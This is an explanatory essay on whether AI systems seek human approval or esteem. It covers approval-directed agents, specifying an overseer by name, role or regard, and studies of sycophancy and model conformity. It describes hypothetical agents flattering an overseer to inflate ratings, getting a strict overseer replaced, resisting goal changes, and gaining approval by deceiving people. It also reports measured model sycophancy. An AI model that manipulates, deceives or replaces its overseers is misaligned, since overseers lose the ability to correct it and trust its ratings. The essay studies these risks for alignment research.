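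Arthur's behaviour also depends on how Hugh rates actions. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so it crosses. If Hugh instead gives 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0 for crossing one that collapses, and 0.995 for the detour in either case, Arthur takes the detour, because it still expects only 0.99 for crossing.

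Arthur doesn't try to make Hugh more generous with his ratings. Suppose Arthur can either mend a leak, which Hugh would rate at 0.6 in his current mood, or flatter him, which he would rate at 0.5. Flattery would also improve Hugh's mood, adding 0.2 to every rating he gives. A system that wanted the highest rating would flatter him and get 0.7. Arthur would mend the leak, because Hugh prefers that in either mood.

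This protection can fail if flattery reverses Hugh's preferences and Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters later. Suppose Hugh would normally rate mending the leak at 0.8 and flattery at 0.2, but would swap the two ratings once flattered. If Arthur thinks it will flatter him with probability *p*, it expects a rating of 0.2 + 0.6*p* for flattery and 0.8 − 0.6*p* for the repair. It will flatter him whenever *p* is above 0.5, so expecting to flatter Hugh can lead Arthur to do it. Christiano suggested asking how Hugh would rate an action if Arthur never took it.

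Arthur seeks Hugh's approval of its actions, not his esteem. It could follow its rule perfectly even if Hugh regarded it as only a tool.

### Building in a human-like drive

Steven Byrnes's Approval Reward would bring a machine closer to wanting esteem, because it makes other people's good feelings about oneself rewarding. Byrnes hasn't decided whether engineers should try to build it into future AI. He expects the most powerful systems to learn by reinforcement, doing more of whatever earns a reward, and thinks they will lack this drive unless programmers deliberately include it. Nobody yet knows how to do that, and even a good copy of the human drive might develop differently in a machine that didn't grow up with a human body among humans. Byrnes strongly doubts that the approach would work, though he can't prove that it wouldn't.

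In his view, rewarding good behaviour would not be enough. If an engineer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices a robot following the rules, he expects the robot to want her to notice it following them. It would then have no reason to follow them when she couldn't find out. Most people, by contrast, take some pride in following rules even when they are alone.

The drive might also make an AI easier to correct. An agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change its goal, because a cure becomes less likely if it stops trying. People are usually more relaxed about changes in their own values. Byrnes thinks this is because their friends and idols admire people who change in the right ways. But he also sees two ways the drive can preserve desires. Wanting approval affects whom a person admires, which then affects whose approval she wants. And someone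 who wants to impress a particular person next year has a reason to keep wanting that until then.

Byrnes thinks current language models behave somewhat as if they had the drive, because they learned to imitate people who have it. He takes no side on whether this behaviour would last in more powerful models.

### Name, role or regard

Suppose an artificial agent called Arthur runs the pumps for a town's water company, where Hugh is the chief engineer. Arthur's designers could use any of three ways to specify whose approval it seeks, which correspond to the three readings of the human desire for esteem.

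| Approver | Matching reading | What happens when Hugh retires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name: "Hugh" | Fixed-group | Arthur still follows Hugh | Hugh dies or changes |
| By role: "whoever oversees me" | Current-group | Arthur follows his successor | The wrong person takes over the role |
| By Arthur's own regard: "whoever judges best" | Admired-judge | Arthur follows whoever has the best record | Other AIs come to count for more than people |

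If the designers name Hugh himself as the overseer, Arthur can keep working after he dies, because it has only ever predicted his ratings. But its predictions will get worse as the town changes, since Hugh can no longer correct them. If a new kind of filter appears ten years later, Arthur has to guess what Hugh would have thought of it, though he never saw one. Arthur might also guess that Hugh would have wanted it to defer to his successor. Christiano intended something like this, since an overseer can approve of a change of overseer like any other action. This works only if Hugh would approve, and he might not if he were vain enough to think nobody could replace him.

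A living Hugh could cause more trouble if he came to believe, for example, that chlorine is a government plot. If Arthur followed Hugh as he is now, the town's water would depend on his delusion, but following Hugh as he was five years ago would mean ignoring everything he has learned since. Hugh could also change if Arthur imagined him reflecting on the question. Christiano worried that a person who thought for a very long time might stop caring about the real world or decide that he was living in a simulation. He therefore preferred to ask what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk.

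"Whoever oversees me" handles an overseer's retirement better because, like Ruth's "my group", it keeps its meaning while the people it refers to change. But it may also fit a thief with the overseer's password. Christiano recognised that someone other than Hugh might enter ratings. He also noted that if Arthur expects a thief's ratings, it may start following them before they appear, which may be what lets the thief in. The designers could specify the "legitimate" overseer, but Arthur would then need a way to tell who that was if two directors each claimed to be in charge.

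An agent that maximised its total ratings might arrange for a more lenient overseer. Suppose a strict engineer would rate its work at 0.6 a day and a lenient one at 0.9. If the agent spent the first day getting the strict engineer replaced, and he gave it 0 for that day, its total after ten days would be 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, compared with 10 × 0.6 = 6 if he had stayed. Christiano's Arthur wouldn't do this unless the strict engineer approved, because it takes the action that its current overseer would rate highest.

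The third method would give the most weight to the best judges. Suppose Arthur weights each judge by how often that judge has been right about leaks. Hugh has been right 70% of the time, and nine AI systems have each been right 95% of the time. Hugh's share of the weight is 0.70/(0.70 + 9 × 0.95), or about 8%. These weights may be sensible for finding leaks, but if Arthur also uses them to decide which district loses its supply in a drought, the AI systems, which don't drink water, will outvote the only human.

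### Whether an AI would care what people think

A reader of one of Byrnes's essays raised a similar worry, using birds as an example. Birds have preferences about food and territory, but people don't care whether birds approve of what they eat. People also care less about approval from those who seem distant or different. An AI with an approval drive might therefore ignore humans and seek approval only from other AIs. The reader concluded that anyone who builds such a drive should make sure it responds to human approval.

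The same reader saw an advantage in letting an AI's values follow people's approval, since few people today would want an AI that still had the colonial values of the 1600s. But a powerful group might capture such an AI, or a majority might approve of something evil.

Byrnes replied that nobody could settle the question without a detailed plan for the AI. Its programmers might be able to adjust parts of it that have no equivalent in a human or animal brain. They would have to list these settings and work out what could go wrong with each, including if the AI modified itself or built a successor. This is a fair reply to the claim that an AI must treat us as we treat birds, but it doesn't show that an AI won't.

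The comparison with birds also overlooks dogs. Many people badly want their dogs to be pleased with them, even though dogs are poor judges of most things, so a large gap in intelligence doesn't stop approval from mattering. But people rarely consider a dog's approval when making major decisions, such as buying a house. An AI might likewise respond strongly to people's approval in everyday dealings but leave them out of its most important decisions.

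Another commenter objected that even a robust desire for human approval would be a poor goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. People want to smile because they are happy, and a machine that maximised smiles wouldn't be good for them. Approval, too, is usually a sign that something has gone well, and a sufficiently clever machine could get it by deceiving people. This is Adam Smith's distinction between wanting praise and wanting to deserve it. Christiano's design partly answers the objection, since Arthur usually gains nothing by changing Hugh's mind. But Hugh might think about a terrible plan for hours and still approve of it.

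### How language models respond to users

Language models already adjust what they write to the person they are answering. *Social Sycophancy* (2025) reports that eight models protected users' self-image 47% more than human advisers did, for example by validating their feelings or accepting a doubtful premise.

Training a language model usually takes at least three stages. The model learns to predict ordinary text, then to imitate example answers, and then to give the kinds of answers people prefer. Researchers have often blamed the last stage for models' flattery. If they are right, it would be natural to say that the model has learned to seek approval.

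Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure flattery and undue agreement in three open models after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one test, users described themselves and their beliefs, then asked which of two views the model supported. The finished models chose the view that fitted the user's beliefs 92% to 94% of the time, up from 71% or 72% after the first stage.

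So a model may flatter people mainly because it learned from flattering examples, and it can do this without wanting approval. Users' approval could still have played an indirect part if developers chose the examples because users liked that style. All three models were small, and larger ones might develop differently.

An experiment in *No Matter Who You Are* (Sun, Jun and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether a model defers to a name or to a role. Chat models usually learn from conversations that label the other speaker with a term such as "user". The researchers trained two models with the label "John" instead, then tested them with five other names from different cultures. The larger model abandoned a correct answer about 55% of the time when John challenged it, and about 54% of the time when the challenge came under another name.

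Training the model with one name, John, apparently taught it to defer to whoever took John's place in the conversation. But John was only a label on ordinary training material, which gave the model little basis for treating him as a particular person. A stronger test would give John a history and opinions, then check whether the model still favoured his opinions when someone else was asking.

Sun and colleagues also looked for patterns of activity inside models that help them recognise whom they are addressing. When they strengthened or weakened these patterns in a chat-trained model, its sycophancy rose or fell as expected in 58 of 60 comparisons. Before chat training, the same model could already recognise an addressee but did not yet defer to one, and changing the patterns had the expected effect in none of 32 comparisons.

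### How language models respond to one another

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) notes that developers increasingly use language models in groups whose members observe and influence one another. In the study, 12 open models each answered questions after seeing seven participants give the same wrong answer. The researchers told each model that these participants belonged either to its own group or to another one. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong answer, alongside the results of a 1990 study of people by Abrams and colleagues.

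| | No groups mentioned | Own group wrong | Other group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (1990) | 32% | 58% | 8% |
| Models, "blue" and "green" groups | 13.3% | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| Models, AI and human groups | 13.3% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Models, different model families | 13.3% | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The colours were meaningless, so they gave the models no information about who was a better judge. In that respect, the result seems to fit the current-group reading better than the admired-judge one. The models also followed AIs more than people, which is consistent with the bird objection, but the difference was small. The figure for human participants isn't reliably different from 13.3%, perhaps because the models assume that participants without a label are human. When the models reasoned step by step, they followed the wrong answer only 6.7% of the time when no groups were mentioned, and most effects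 of group membership disappeared.

One result suggests that the models weren't conforming for the reasons people do. Someone who goes along with a group because she fears its disapproval should find it easier to disagree when she isn't alone. In Solomon Asch's experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. But an ally from the majority's own group made almost no difference to Soffer and colleagues' models. When the majority came from the model's group and the ally from the other group, the models followed the majority more often, 21.4% of the time on average.

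Asch's experiment is so famous that descriptions of it appear in the text models learn from. Participants judged which line matched another in length, after several accomplices of the experimenter had given the same wrong answer. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) repeated the experiment with gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model never conformed when the instructions described a routine group task, but it gave the group's wrong answer 83.3% of the time when they said it was taking part in a replication of Asch's experiment. In some of these answers, it stated the correct length and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway.

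The model seems to have given the result expected of a participant, though the word "conformity" in its instructions may also have been a hint. When invented symbols replaced the lines, the rate was 39.2%. Two Llama models hardly conformed under either set of instructions, so the result doesn't hold for language models in general.

### Testing for a wish for esteem

A model can agree with someone without desiring esteem. It may be copying agreeable examples, treating the other person's answer as evidence, or acting out a famous experiment. Describing a desire for esteem in a model's instructions doesn't necessarily give it that desire either. Bose found that telling gpt-oss-120B that it valued group harmony, among other things, raised its conformity in the named experiment to 96.7%, but the model may have just been following the instruction.

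A better test would require an agent to give up something for approval that brings no other benefit. Suppose an agent earns points for repairing software and can spend some of them to let a reviewer see that it did the work. The reviewer can't award points, affect the agent's training or talk to anybody who can. An agent that wanted only points would spend none. If the agent being tested did spend some, researchers could replace the reviewer and see whether it still spent points to show its work to the original reviewer, to whoever now had the job, or only to reviewers who were good judges of software.

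The result would still be hard to interpret. A model has learned from the writing of people who like to get credit, so it might give up the points because a person would. Researchers could check whether it still gave up points when more were required, and when the task was unlike any in a psychology textbook.

### Fitting in with a community

An agent might also behave acceptably without seeking any particular person's approval. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) start by observing that people act differently with friends, with family and at work. They suggest that the brain selects an action much as a language model generates its next word, by producing a likely continuation of the situation so far.

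Their theory depends on three definitions. A convention is behaviour that people repeat because of precedent. A sanction is anything that conveys social approval or disapproval. A norm is behaviour that a widespread convention of sanctioning encourages. If people in a queue generally glare at anyone who pushes in, waiting one's turn is a norm. A person may learn it from the glares and later follow it out of habit, without thinking about what anyone will say.

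Leibo and colleagues prefer this approach to the usual idea of alignment, in which an AI serves the goals of one person or a deep objective that everybody shares. They argue that societies have ways of preventing and resolving conflicts, so they work even though their members want incompatible things. An AI system should therefore meet the standards of the setting it is in. For example, an assistant for comedy writers can make jokes that would be out of place in customer service.

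When a community's standards change, an agent that keeps its old habits will start to behave badly by the new standards. Leibo and colleagues say that no individual acting alone can change what is appropriate among strangers, but a community can. Friends can change their arrangements more easily, for example by taking turns to pay for dinner. An agent that keeps learning from approval and disapproval can follow these changes, but it will also follow changes for the worse. Leibo and colleagues accept that shared standards sometimes keep bad behaviour going.

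The community's membership can also change. Suppose Arthur, an AI agent, moderates an online forum for 200 beekeepers, 40 of whom (20%) think advertisements are acceptable. Then 1,000 other AI agents join and approve of every advertisement, so 1,040 of the 1,200 members, or about 87%, now approve. If Arthur learns from all members equally, it will start allowing advertisements, even though no beekeeper has changed their mind.

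Leibo and colleagues offer a partial answer. They think an AI's membership of a political community depends partly on whether people recognise it as a member. If Arthur counts only the members whom the beekeepers recognise, approval stays at 20%. But this stops helping once the beekeepers have drifted away and only machines are left.

Communities of machines can also fail for reasons unrelated to conformity. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 GPT-4o agents that had to earn and share resources to survive. The population soon collapsed when the researchers removed benevolence from the agents' values, but changing how much the agents valued conformity made almost no difference. An agent that took its standards from such a community could learn to treat betrayal as normal.
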